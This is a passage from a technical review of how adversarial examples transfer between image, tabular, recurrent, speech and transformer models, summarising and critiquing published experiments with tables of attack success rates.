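The perturbations were also large. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise the black background from 0 to 0.3 and lower the white ink from 1 to 0.7, which removes 60% of the contrast between them. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Transfer depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. Against a network that Papernot and colleagues had trained themselves, the transfer rate rose from 22% at ε = 0.25 to 85% at ε = 0.5.

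All these attacks were also untargeted. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4s or 8s, and at ε = 0.25 it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s. One might expect the labels to concentrate in a couple of classes like this if the perturbation is mostly damaging the image. An attacker who needed a particular wrong label would have succeeded much less often.

### Gradient masking

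A model without useful gradients can still have adversarial samples, as the two-input example shows. If its score is multiplied by 1,000, 0.3 becomes 300. Every label stays the same, but the probability of class 1 is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The input gradient rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who trains an ordinary logistic regression model on this classifier's labels should recover weights roughly proportional to (3, −2). FGSM on that substitute gives the same change as before, −0.1 and +0.1, which lowers the scaled classifier's score from 300 to −200.

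Papernot and colleagues call defences of this kind gradient masking, and count replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier as an example. They tested two defences. The first was adversarial training with FGSM samples, at two values of ε:

| ε in training | ε in attack | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on a substitute, tried on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
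| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The figures are the target's error rates. In the top two rows, the attacker without access to the target does far better than the one with access, so most of the apparent robustness came from gradients that pointed FGSM in the wrong direction. Training with ε = 0.3 removed nearly all of this gap. Papernot and colleagues conclude that defenders should train against large perturbations. But the bottom two rows involve only FGSM, and Kurakin and colleagues later found that iterated attacks broke ImageNet networks trained on one-step adversarial samples.

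The second defence was defensive distillation, which raises the logits much as multiplying the score by 1,000 does. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network. It succeeded through a substitute model at every distillation temperature tested, because the substitute had learned the distilled network's labels but not its flat gradients.

One-step samples made on another network also fooled Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network more often than samples made on the network itself. Such a result suggests gradient masking and is easy to test for. If transferred samples do worse than direct ones, however, masking is still possible, because the substitute may be a poor match for the target.

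Papernot and colleagues also tried to defend the classifier on Google's service by adding adversarial samples to the data they uploaded. Samples from a new substitute still fooled the retrained model 94.2% of the time after three rounds of substitute training and 100% after six. Proper adversarial training generates new samples during training, which the service couldn't do, so this is a weak test of the defence.

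### Newer tests on tables and image features

Banks, hospitals and security teams keep much of their data in tables, where ensembles of decision trees are often at least as accurate as neural networks. Two common kinds are the random forest, in which many trees vote, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. Researchers now treat transfer as a standard way to attack such models. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, tests a random forest on FGSM and PGD samples made on a convolutional network, because the forest has no loss to differentiate.

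The closest recent counterpart to the 2016 matrix is *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). They tested nine models against each other on three datasets, covering credit applications, phishing web addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. Altered rows had to obey the rules of their dataset, so a salary, for instance, couldn't become negative. The attack starts with gradient steps and then runs an evolutionary search, which is the only part that works on trees because it needs no gradients.

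These are their results for the random forest. Each figure is the share of cases from the attacked class that the forest still classified correctly, so a low number means a successful attack. The first four sources are neural networks designed for tabular data.

| Source of samples | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered data) | 64.6% | 95.9% | 49.3% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
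| STG | 55.4% | 78.4% | 47.2% |
| TabNet | 28.1% | 87.5% | 11.9% |
| TabTransformer | 21.3% | 79.9% | 39.6% |
| The forest itself | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |

Adversarial samples made on neural networks can clearly fool a forest, even on data where stray grey pixels can't explain the result, but no network's samples did so reliably. Samples from RLN were highly effective on credit data and had almost no effect on intensive-care data, while those from STG did little damage on any dataset. An attacker would therefore have trouble predicting which network to train as a substitute, and a single rate, such as the 87.42% from 2016, doesn't represent transfer to trees in general.

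On the credit data, samples made on RLN and on a fifth network, VIME, did far more damage to the forest than the direct attack did. VIME's samples cut the forest's accuracy to 6.5%. As with gradient masking, testing the forest only with the direct attack would have made it look more robust than it was. In the opposite direction, samples made on the forest lowered VIME's accuracy from 67.1% to 53.4%. The drop may be this small because the attack available on forests is weaker, so it is still hard to judge how well samples made on trees transfer.

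Djilani and colleagues were mainly interested in two newer models, TabPFN and TabICL, which are transformers already trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. They classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it, so an attacker who has some labelled data can skip training a substitute. On the intensive-care data, samples made on TabICL reduced the random forest's figure from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. TabNet's samples were less effective against XGBoost, leaving it at 67.4%, but more effective against the forest.

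*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports another experiment, on CIFAR-10 classifiers whose only input is a histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed summary of which way the edges run in each part of the image. (These are gradients of brightness across the image, not the input gradient.) The FGSM and PGD samples came from VGG16, a convolutional network, and the targets were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, two SVMs and a small neural network. Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, so a classifier that started at 50% would end somewhere between about 42% and 20%. This extends the 2016 finding to colour photographs and to models that never receive the raw pixels, although a 16.6% drop is modest.

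An attacker who can query a tree ensemble may not need a neural network. Decision-based attacks start from an input that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original input, checking the label as they go. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes such an attack for tabular data. It succeeded against a decision tree 97.61% of the time on forest-cover data but only 32.37% on credit-card applications. On the credit-card data, it succeeded more often against two neural networks, at 60.70% and 62.43%. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, researchers still don't clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic constraints.

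Such attacks also allow trees to serve as sources. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran one on random forests and XGBoost models that detect network intrusions, then tested the resulting samples on each of the other models. When source and target had trained on the same dataset, 89% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Between models trained on two different datasets, the rate was 5% to 44%, even though both datasets had been reduced to ten features with the same meaning. They attribute the drop to the small overlap between the datasets. A detector trained on one network's traffic may also mislabel another network's unaltered traffic, which makes the cross-dataset rates harder to interpret. In the 2016 experiments, each source had learned either from the same dataset as its target or from labels that the target supplied, so those experiments did not test transfer between models trained independently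 on different datasets.

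## Transfer to and between recurrent networks

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that gradient attacks can be applied to recurrent networks, but they never tried their altered reviews on a second model. Later researchers tested transfer involving recurrent networks on program behaviour, speech and a physics problem, and found transfer rates from 0% to 100%.

### Classifiers of program behaviour

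Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) describe *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against RNNs* as the first study to evaluate transfer among recurrent networks. Their classifiers read the first 140 requests that a program makes to the operating system and label the program malicious or benign. The 15 target classifiers were eight recurrent networks, two feed-forward networks and five others, including a linear SVM and a decision tree. The researchers developed the attacks on a substitute GRU trained on the target's labels. An attack succeeded if the target labelled an altered malicious program benign.

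These are the results for ten of the targets. The last column gives the average number of requests added in successful attacks, as a share of the 140.

| Target | Success rate | Requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 8.4% |
| LSTM | 100% | 3.2% |
| GRU | 99.71% | 5.6% |
| Two-layer LSTM | 89.89% | 20.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 91.09% | 20.0% |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM | 91.75% | 29.6% |
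| Fully connected network | 99.90% | 6.2% |
| Convolutional network | 94.44% | 13.0% |
| Linear SVM | 99.86% | 4.8% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 3.3% |

(A bidirectional network reads the sequence in both directions.)

These results show no sign of a barrier to transfer between recurrent and feed-forward models. Samples crafted on the GRU worked about as well on the fully connected network as on another GRU, and the hardest targets were recurrent.

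However, Rosenberg and colleagues checked each sample against the target as they made it, and kept changing it until the target mislabeled it. The ordinary transfer rate, for finished samples tried on the target only once, would presumably be lower.

Random changes also did surprisingly well under this procedure. They fooled the bidirectional LSTM 87.41% of the time, compared with 91.09% for changes chosen with the GRU. On the two-layer version, the figures were 70.14% and 91.75%. The random attacks needed 50% to 60% more additions, so the GRU's derivatives carried useful information about the other networks. But on the bidirectional LSTM, using those derivatives mostly reduced the number of additions, and raised the success rate by only about 4 percentage points.

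Rosenberg and colleagues argue that adversarial samples should transfer easily from more general models to simpler ones, and they treat a feed-forward network as a recurrent network whose recurrent weights are zero. As evidence, they compare transfer from a two-layer GRU to a one-layer bidirectional LSTM (94.58% success) with transfer from a one-layer GRU to a two-layer bidirectional LSTM (91.75%), but this comparison changes both the source and the target. Against the same one-layer target, the deeper GRU's success rate was only 3.5 points higher than the shallow one's, and it needed more additions (24.3% against 20.0%). They never used a feed-forward network as the source, so their results don't show whether transfer from feed-forward to recurrent networks is weaker.

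### Film reviews

In the same study's one test on text, the target was an LSTM that classified film reviews from their first 80 words, and the source was again a GRU substitute. The attack succeeded every time and added an average of 9 words. Because the attacker again consulted the target, the test does not measure how often altered reviews would transfer if they were completed without consulting it. Both networks were recurrent, so the test also does not measure transfer between LSTMs and convolutional networks or transformers.

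For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the 2016 word-replacement attack on the same LSTM with full access to it. This attack also always succeeded, but it changed 51.25% of the words. The comparison does not show that a substitute's derivatives are better than the target's own, because one attack adds words and the other replaces them. The 2016 attack also replaced only 13% of the words in its original experiment, so the share it has to replace evidently varies a lot from one network to another.

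### Speech recognisers with identical training

With full access to DeepSpeech, a recogniser built on an LSTM, Carlini and Wagner could make it output any phrase they chose. Such samples turned out to transfer very badly. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, cite earlier work in which transfer was close to 0% even between recognisers with the same architecture, training data, hyperparameters and random seed. (Two such training runs can still end with different weights, presumably because GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.)

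To find the cause, they first removed or changed parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they did. They therefore built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for recordings of a single spoken number from "one" to "nine". It works in four steps:

1. Split the recording into short overlapping frames.
2. Summarise the frequencies in each frame with a fixed formula, known as MFCC.
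3. Use a network with a simple recurrent layer to predict a character for each frame.
4. Merge the characters into a word, so that "ssiiixx" becomes "six".

Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies on exactly the same setup. They made targeted samples on each copy, with at least 99% confidence in the chosen word and no limit on the size of the perturbation, and tried them on the other four. Then they changed one feature of the design, retrained all five copies and repeated the test:

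| Change to the recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of characters | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |

The jump from 42% to 88% is the most direct evidence in these studies that recurrence hinders transfer. But the effect is limited, since the version in the next row kept its recurrent layer and transfer was still almost complete. Two recurrent networks can evidently share nearly all their adversarial samples if each outputs a single label.

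Removing recurrence doesn't guarantee transfer either. Abdullah and colleagues also trained full-size recognisers without recurrent layers on about 1,000 hours of speech, and none of the samples transferred between them. They attribute this to the models' size and the complexity of their outputs, which would hide the effect of any single component.

*SoK* (2021), a survey of speech recognition security, suggests that the earlier samples failed to transfer because they were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech, and disputes that similarity between models matters most. Its example is CommanderSong, an attack that used a model of random noise to make its samples more robust, after which they transferred from an open-source recogniser to one from the company iFlytek. But CommanderSong hides commands in music, so it isn't comparable with attacks that add faint noise to speech.

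Results from the small recognisers only partly support this explanation. If the samples were overfitting, more optimisation should make them transfer worse. That happened in the version without MFCC, where the rate fell from 65% after 50 iterations to 57% after 500. In the original version, the number of iterations made little difference.

### Why a chosen transcript is a harder goal than a wrong label

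An attacker who wants any wrong digit can accept nine of the ten possible answers, while one who wants a particular five-word sentence, from a vocabulary of 170,000 words, can accept only one of about 10²⁶. The attacker can still fool the source network without great difficulty, by optimising the input until the transcript is exactly right. For the attack to transfer, however, the target network must make the same series of errors on that input without any further adjustment.

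The results for four-number recordings fit a simple model in which each word transfers independently with a probability of 0.42. The probability that all four transfer is then 0.42⁴, or 3%, close to the measured rate of 4%. For 15 words, which Abdullah and colleagues give as the average length of an English sentence, it would be about two in a million. The words in a real sentence aren't independent, but the calculation shows that whole transcripts can very rarely transfer even if each word transfers fairly well.

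Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested the same idea on images in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, specifying its first k answers in order, such as "car", then "bird", then "frog", rather than only its top answer. As k grew, the attack still succeeded on the source classifier more than 95% of the time, but transfer fell from over 30% at k = 1 to nearly 10%, which they treat as chance level.

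For speech, they also tried the easier goal of only inserting the word "But" at the start of the transcript. They trained five small recognisers, and on average 18% of the samples made for one recogniser had this effect on another. Earlier tests with whole sentences had found 0%, but those tests used other models, so the easier goal may not explain the whole difference.

### Speech models with self-supervised pretraining

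Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real-world recognisers would probably remain resistant to transferred targeted samples. Later the same year, Olivier and colleagues (Abdullah among them) reported a large exception for models that use self-supervised pretraining. These models first learn from recordings without transcripts, by predicting hidden parts of the audio from the rest, and then train on transcribed speech. The self-supervised models they tested, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, have no recurrent layers and instead combine convolutional layers with a transformer, which lets every moment of the recording influence every other directly.

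The researchers took 85 short recordings and gave each one another sentence of similar length as its target. They optimised the perturbation against Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together, and used a third model to decide which version to keep. On average the perturbations were 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. They then played the finished samples to 12 other models:

| Target models | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
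|---|---|---|
| Six with pretraining on the same kind of data as the sources | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two with pretraining on partly or wholly different data | 20–22% | 100% |
| Three without self-supervised pretraining or recurrent layers | 6–8% | 63–91% |
| One without such pretraining, with recurrent layers (CRDNN) | 5.9% | 86% |

The targeted score is 1 minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, and the untargeted score is the word error rate against what the speaker said. A targeted score of 50% could therefore mean that every transcript was half right and none was exact, so this measure is much more lenient than the one Abdullah and colleagues used.

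The last row reports a rare test of transfer from feed-forward networks to a recurrent one. CRDNN, the recurrent model, resisted the targeted attack, but so did the three non-recurrent models without pretraining. The untargeted attack damaged CRDNN's transcripts about as badly as theirs. Recurrence therefore made no visible difference, although a single recurrent model is a small sample.

To check that pretraining was responsible, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec2 with and without it. They scored characters instead of words and used a weaker attack, with one source model and 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Samples made on pretrained models scored 25% to 47% on other pretrained models but only 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Samples made on models without pretraining scored below 4% on the pretrained models. Between the two models without pretraining, the scores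 were 19% and 23%, about what two unrelated sentences would give by chance.

The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have confounded the comparison, so the researchers included a pretrained model that had learned from only 10 hours of transcribed speech. Its word error rate was 11.1%, similar to the 9.1% and 11.3% of the models without pretraining. It was just as vulnerable a target as the more accurate pretrained models, so poor accuracy doesn't explain why the models without pretraining were more resistant.

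To transfer, the attack needed dropout to stay on in the source model during optimisation, as well as pretraining. Without dropout, it worked faster on the source model but no longer transferred.

The two speech studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Abdullah and colleagues tested models without self-supervised pretraining, and Olivier and colleagues also found that such models resist transferred attacks. Neither tested a recurrent network with such pretraining, so it is unclear whether pretraining would overcome the loss of transfer that the recurrent layer caused in the small recognisers.

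### A recurrent network that predicts fluid flow

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studies four neural operators, networks that take the conditions of a physical system and predict a whole field, such as the pressure at every point. Each network receives 102 numbers describing a heat exchanger: the speed and temperature of the fluid at the inlet, and the heat entering at 100 positions along the wall. It outputs 15,908 numbers for the pressure and velocity inside. One network, S-DeepONet, reads the heat values in order with a GRU, and the other three are feed-forward. All four have errors of only 1.3% to 1.5% on ordinary inputs.

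In this regression task, the attack counts as a success if it changes the network's prediction by more than 30%. For the transfer test, the attacker could replace one of the 102 inputs with any value within one standard deviation of that input's average. The attacker searched without gradients, keeping a population of candidate changes, combining them at random and retaining the better ones.

| Source | Target: S-DeepONet (GRU) | Target: MIMONet | Target: NOMAD | Target: POD-DeepONet |
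|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| NOMAD | 36.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| POD-DeepONet | 11.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| S-DeepONet (GRU) | 83.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 6.4% |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the GRU network's weakness is highly specific to its architecture, and the last row seems to support them. In the other rows, however, each feed-forward network's perturbations reached the 30% threshold on that same network only 9% to 12.5% of the time, even though Roy and colleagues describe the attacks used in the test as successful. Those perturbations reached the threshold on the GRU network at least as often. A simpler explanation is that the GRU network may just be easier to push past the threshold than the other three, in which case samples made on it would fail elsewhere even if all four networks were sensitive to the same inputs.

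They also suggest that the GRU makes the network unusually sensitive to the last few heat values, which it reads just before producing its output. This explanation fits attacks on several inputs better than those in the transfer test. When the attacker could change only one input of the GRU network, 79% of successful attacks changed the inlet speed or temperature, as did every successful single-input attack on the other three networks.

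There are also few samples. Roy and colleagues used 50 test cases and kept only the successful attacks. The percentages in the last row are consistent with 1, 2, 3 and 39 out of 47. Those for MIMONet and NOMAD are consistent with totals as small as 8 and 11, so the 36.4% could be 4 out of 11 samples.

A larger problem is that Roy and colleagues measure success by comparing the network's new prediction with its old one, not with a simulation of the altered conditions. Changing the inlet speed also changes the true flow, so part of the 30% may be a correct response. The 2016 paper has the same problem with its synthetic sequences. Random changes to one input moved the predictions this far in under 1% of trials, which shows that the search found unusually influential changes but not that the networks responded to them incorrectly.

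### Comparing the three sets of results

| Study | Output | Goal | Size of change | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | one of two labels | the other label | 3–30% of the sequence length added | 90–100%, consulting the target |
| Abdullah and colleagues, small recogniser | one word | a chosen word | no limit | 42% |
| Abdullah and colleagues, full-size recognisers | a transcript | a chosen transcript | no limit | 0% |
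| Olivier and colleagues, pretrained targets | a transcript | a chosen transcript | 3% of the amplitude | 20–81% of words |
| Roy and colleagues, GRU source | 15,908 numbers | a shift of over 30% | one of 102 inputs | 2–6% |

The difference in goals has the best evidence, because Abdullah and colleagues varied the output while keeping the rest of the recogniser nearly the same. The transfer rate was 99% for one label, 42% for a word spelled out in characters and 4% for four words. Attacks on the program classifiers had the easiest goal, because with only two labels any wrong answer is also the target.

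Querying the target during the attack probably matters too. Rosenberg and colleagues could keep changing a sample until it fooled the target, whereas the speech researchers had to submit finished samples. Random changes also succeeded often, which suggests that querying accounts for a good part of the 90% to 100% success rate, but nobody has measured how much.

Abdullah and colleagues set no limit on perturbation size, so it can't explain why the speech samples failed to transfer. It could explain some of the gap between the program classifiers and the neural operators, because an attacker who may add 42 requests to a sequence has far more room for error than one who may change a single number. When the search could change three inputs instead of one, the share of cases in which it moved the GRU network's predictions past the threshold rose from 17.1% to 94.5%, but Roy and colleagues report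 transfer only for single-input attacks.

Differences in attack method also complicate the comparison. The neural-operator results come from a search that never uses the source model's gradients, so they provide little evidence about whether FGSM or PGD samples would transfer. On 50 test cases, a single-input version of PGD succeeded against the GRU network only 8% of the time, compared with 26% for the gradient-free search. A transfer test with PGD would therefore have had few successful samples to start from.

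Recurrence itself explains the least about whether samples transfer. It roughly halved the transfer rate in one small recogniser, but full-size recognisers without it did no better than DeepSpeech, and the GRU's samples fooled feed-forward program classifiers as readily as recurrent ones. There is less evidence on transfer from feed-forward to recurrent models, consisting of CRDNN's 86% word error rate and the 12% to 36% in the GRU column of the neural-operator table. Neither result comes from the task that Papernot and colleagues began with, where a finished review would have to fool a second text classifier at the first attempt.

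## Transfer between convolutional networks, vision transformers and state-space models

Researchers have tested transfer between image networks much more thoroughly than transfer to recurrent ones. Liu and colleagues ran the first large study on ImageNet in 2016, when most of the evidence still came from MNIST digits. All five of their networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Three were ResNets of different depths (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152), and the other two, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each have their own design.

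### Wrong labels transfer, chosen labels do not

Liu and colleagues controlled the size of their perturbations through the optimiser's step size. Small steps gave the tiny perturbations that transferred poorly. Most of their tables use samples made with larger steps, which changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale.

At that perturbation size, 61% to 95% of the untargeted samples made on one network fooled another. Targeted samples always fooled the network they were made on, but another network gave them the chosen label at most 4% of the time. Larger perturbations did not help them transfer. Even when Liu and colleagues counted any sample whose chosen class was among the other network's top five predictions, the highest success rate was 10%.

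They then made samples on four networks at once and tried them on the fifth. For a targeted sample, the attacker minimises:

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + α₄p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the four networks give to the chosen class, and the weights α add up to 1. The table shows the share of samples that succeeded on each target network. "Single" gives the range over the four possible sources, and "ensemble" the result from all four together.

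| Target | Untargeted, single | Untargeted, ensemble | Targeted, single | Targeted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The untargeted ensemble samples also had smaller perturbations, about 17 instead of 23. The targeted ones had larger perturbations, about 30, but their size can't explain the gain, because enlarging the perturbations made on a single network had not helped.

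Targeted attacks worked best against the three ResNets, each of which had two closely similar networks among the sources. Similarity mattered less for untargeted attacks. Samples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, compared with 87% for ResNet-101 and 82% for ResNet-50.

Ensembles also worked better against the commercial service Clarifai.com. The service gave a label close to the attacker's choice for 18% of the targeted samples made on an ensemble and 2% of those made on VGG-16. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye which labels were close.

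One-step targeted attacks failed even on the source network. They move the image along a single line, so the attacker can choose only how far to move it, and few classes lie on that line. In a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient direction for one photograph, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

### Why averaging over networks helps

Liu and colleagues found that their networks' input gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. Yet the networks' decision boundaries nearly coincided on a plane through one photograph. The main exception was a small region close to the original image where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label, and an adversarial example that stops in such a region will not transfer to the other networks.

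Adversarial examples can transfer between networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, because a large perturbation can have enough effect even if only a small part of it points the right way. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and combines a shared part of length 0.2 with a private part that is perpendicular to the other networks' private parts. The cosine similarity between two gradients is then 0.04. A perturbation of size 23 along one gradient therefore moves the image by 0.9 along the other, and changes smaller than 2 were enough to fool a network when they pointed in the best direction.

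Averaging the gradients of four such networks keeps the part they share and halves the part specific to each. The similarity to a fifth network's gradient rises from 0.04 to 0.076, so a perturbation of size 17 moves the image by 1.3 along that gradient. Real attacks take many steps and the gradients change along the way, but the same reasoning applies at each step.

Liu and colleagues found that one-step attacks gained little from an ensemble. They suggest this is because the combined gradient is almost perpendicular to each network's own gradient. However, if four perpendicular gradients have equal length, each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to their sum, so the explanation only works if some gradients are much longer than others.

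Dong and colleagues (2017) found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that ensemble attacks worked better when they averaged the networks' logits than when they averaged probabilities or losses. When an attack averages probabilities, it can neglect a network it hasn't fooled. If three networks give the chosen class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the average is 0.74 and the loss is only 0.30. A small change in the fourth network's logits hardly affects this loss. This may be why Liu and colleagues' ensemble samples got the chosen label from their own source networks only 63% to 99% of the time. Averaging logits preserves every network's influence, but that doesn't explain why it also worked better than averaging losses, which gives the network that hasn't been fooled the most influence.

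### Momentum

Dong and colleagues also averaged over time. Their method changes the basic iterative method, which had transferred less well than a single large step. Instead of following the current gradient, the attacker follows a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ)/‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁))

Dividing by the L1 norm gives every step's gradient the same weight, and μ sets how quickly the total forgets old gradients.

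For example, suppose the scaled derivative for one pixel is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 in four successive steps. The basic iterative method alternately raises and lowers the pixel, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, all positive, so the attack raises the pixel all four times.

According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Dong and colleagues argued that momentum steadies the direction of the steps and helps the attack escape weak local maxima of the loss. Momentum may also help simply because fewer pixels reverse direction, which makes the average change larger, as it is with FGSM.

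### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2021

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them in every layer. It does not need the small sliding filters that define a convolutional network. When vision transformers became competitive, researchers asked whether adversarial samples would still transfer between such different designs.

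The first studies mostly found that attacks transferred poorly between these architectures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that FGSM samples made on convolutional networks rarely fooled transformers. Samples made on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often, and samples transferred well between networks of similar structure.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested each pair of networks on 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and the momentum method, and reported whichever transferred best. The budget was about 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 16/255 on ImageNet. These are the results for a large transformer, ViT-L-16, and a convolutional network called BiT-M-R50, which its developers had first trained on a larger image collection:

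| Source | Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R50 | ViT-L-16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50 | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that samples do not readily transfer between the two kinds of network. The first row fits that conclusion much better than the second. Transfer could also be weak within a family. Samples made on one of two BiT networks of different sizes fooled the other only 28% of the time on ImageNet, and 24.9% in the other direction. Attackers with full access fooled the transformers as easily as any other network, so the low rates in the first row do not mean that transformers are robust.

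One proposed defence uses both kinds of network together. It held up well against attackers without access to the networks, but attackers with full access defeated it by blending the gradients of both.

Later that year, researchers designed attacks specifically to use transformers as sources. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) treats the layers of a single transformer as an ensemble of classifiers, which considerably raised the success rate on other networks. The attack in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) ignores the part of the gradient that passes through the attention calculation and changes only some of the patches at each step, so that the sample fits the source less closely. From tests on eight transformers and seven convolutional networks, the paper concludes that samples transfer even between very different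 architectures.

### The same networks under better attacks

How much of the early gap came from the networks, and how much from the attacks? Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, provide a direct comparison. They made untargeted samples on ResNet-50 with many different attacks, always with a budget of 16/255 and the same 1,000 images. The last two columns average their success rates over three other convolutional networks and four transformers:

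| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Variance tuning adjusts the gradient at the current image towards the average gradient at nearby images, so it is also a form of averaging. GRA is a later gradient-based attack.

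Changing only the attack, with the same source, targets and budget, raised the success rate on transformers from 12% to 63%. Success on the source, ResNet-50, barely predicted this difference, because four of the five attacks fooled it at least 97% of the time. Every attack succeeded less often on transformers than on convolutional networks, but the ratio between the two success rates shrank from 2.4 to 1.3. Success also varied widely among the transformers, with GRA fooling the original ViT 46.3% of the time and Visformer 72.9%.

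These figures cover only one source network, which is convolutional. Wang and colleagues also warn that unequal settings have distorted earlier comparisons. When they ran all the attacks under the same conditions, some published attacks did not beat established baselines.

### Adversarially trained sources

How a source network was trained can affect transfer more than its architecture does. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial samples on four small networks (three convolutional, one transformer) and tested them on eight larger ones (seven convolutional, one transformer). They used a standard and an adversarially trained version of each network.

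Awad and colleagues used momentum integrated gradients with a perturbation budget of 16/255. This attack averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel values and then applies momentum. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. "Robust" means adversarially trained. The architecture rows are averages of their results for individual pairs.

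| Source → target | Standard → standard | Standard → robust | Robust → standard | Robust → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 54.9% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 49.4% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 48.3% | 39.5% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 48.1% | 26.6% | 13.2% |
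| Unaltered images | 78.3% | 64.3% | 78.3% | 64.3% |

(Their text gives 11.95% instead of 6.9% for transfer between robust transformers, but only 6.9% is consistent with their overall average.)

Samples made on robust networks transferred better on average to both standard and robust targets. Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a defence that protects one network also makes it a better tool for attacking others. They suggest that robust networks rely on features such as an animal's head and legs, which other networks also use, while standard networks rely more on fine texture.

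They emphasise that robust networks are especially good at fooling each other, but robust networks also have lower accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial samples from robust sources reduced accuracy by about the same amount in standard and robust targets, 52 and 51 percentage points. Samples from standard sources reduced the accuracy of robust targets by only 16 points.

The robust networks had also been trained against perturbations of only 2/255, an eighth of the size used in this test, and direct PGD attacks at 5/255 had already reduced their accuracy to under 13%. The results therefore don't show that adversarial samples made on one robust network fool another at the perturbation sizes they were trained to resist.

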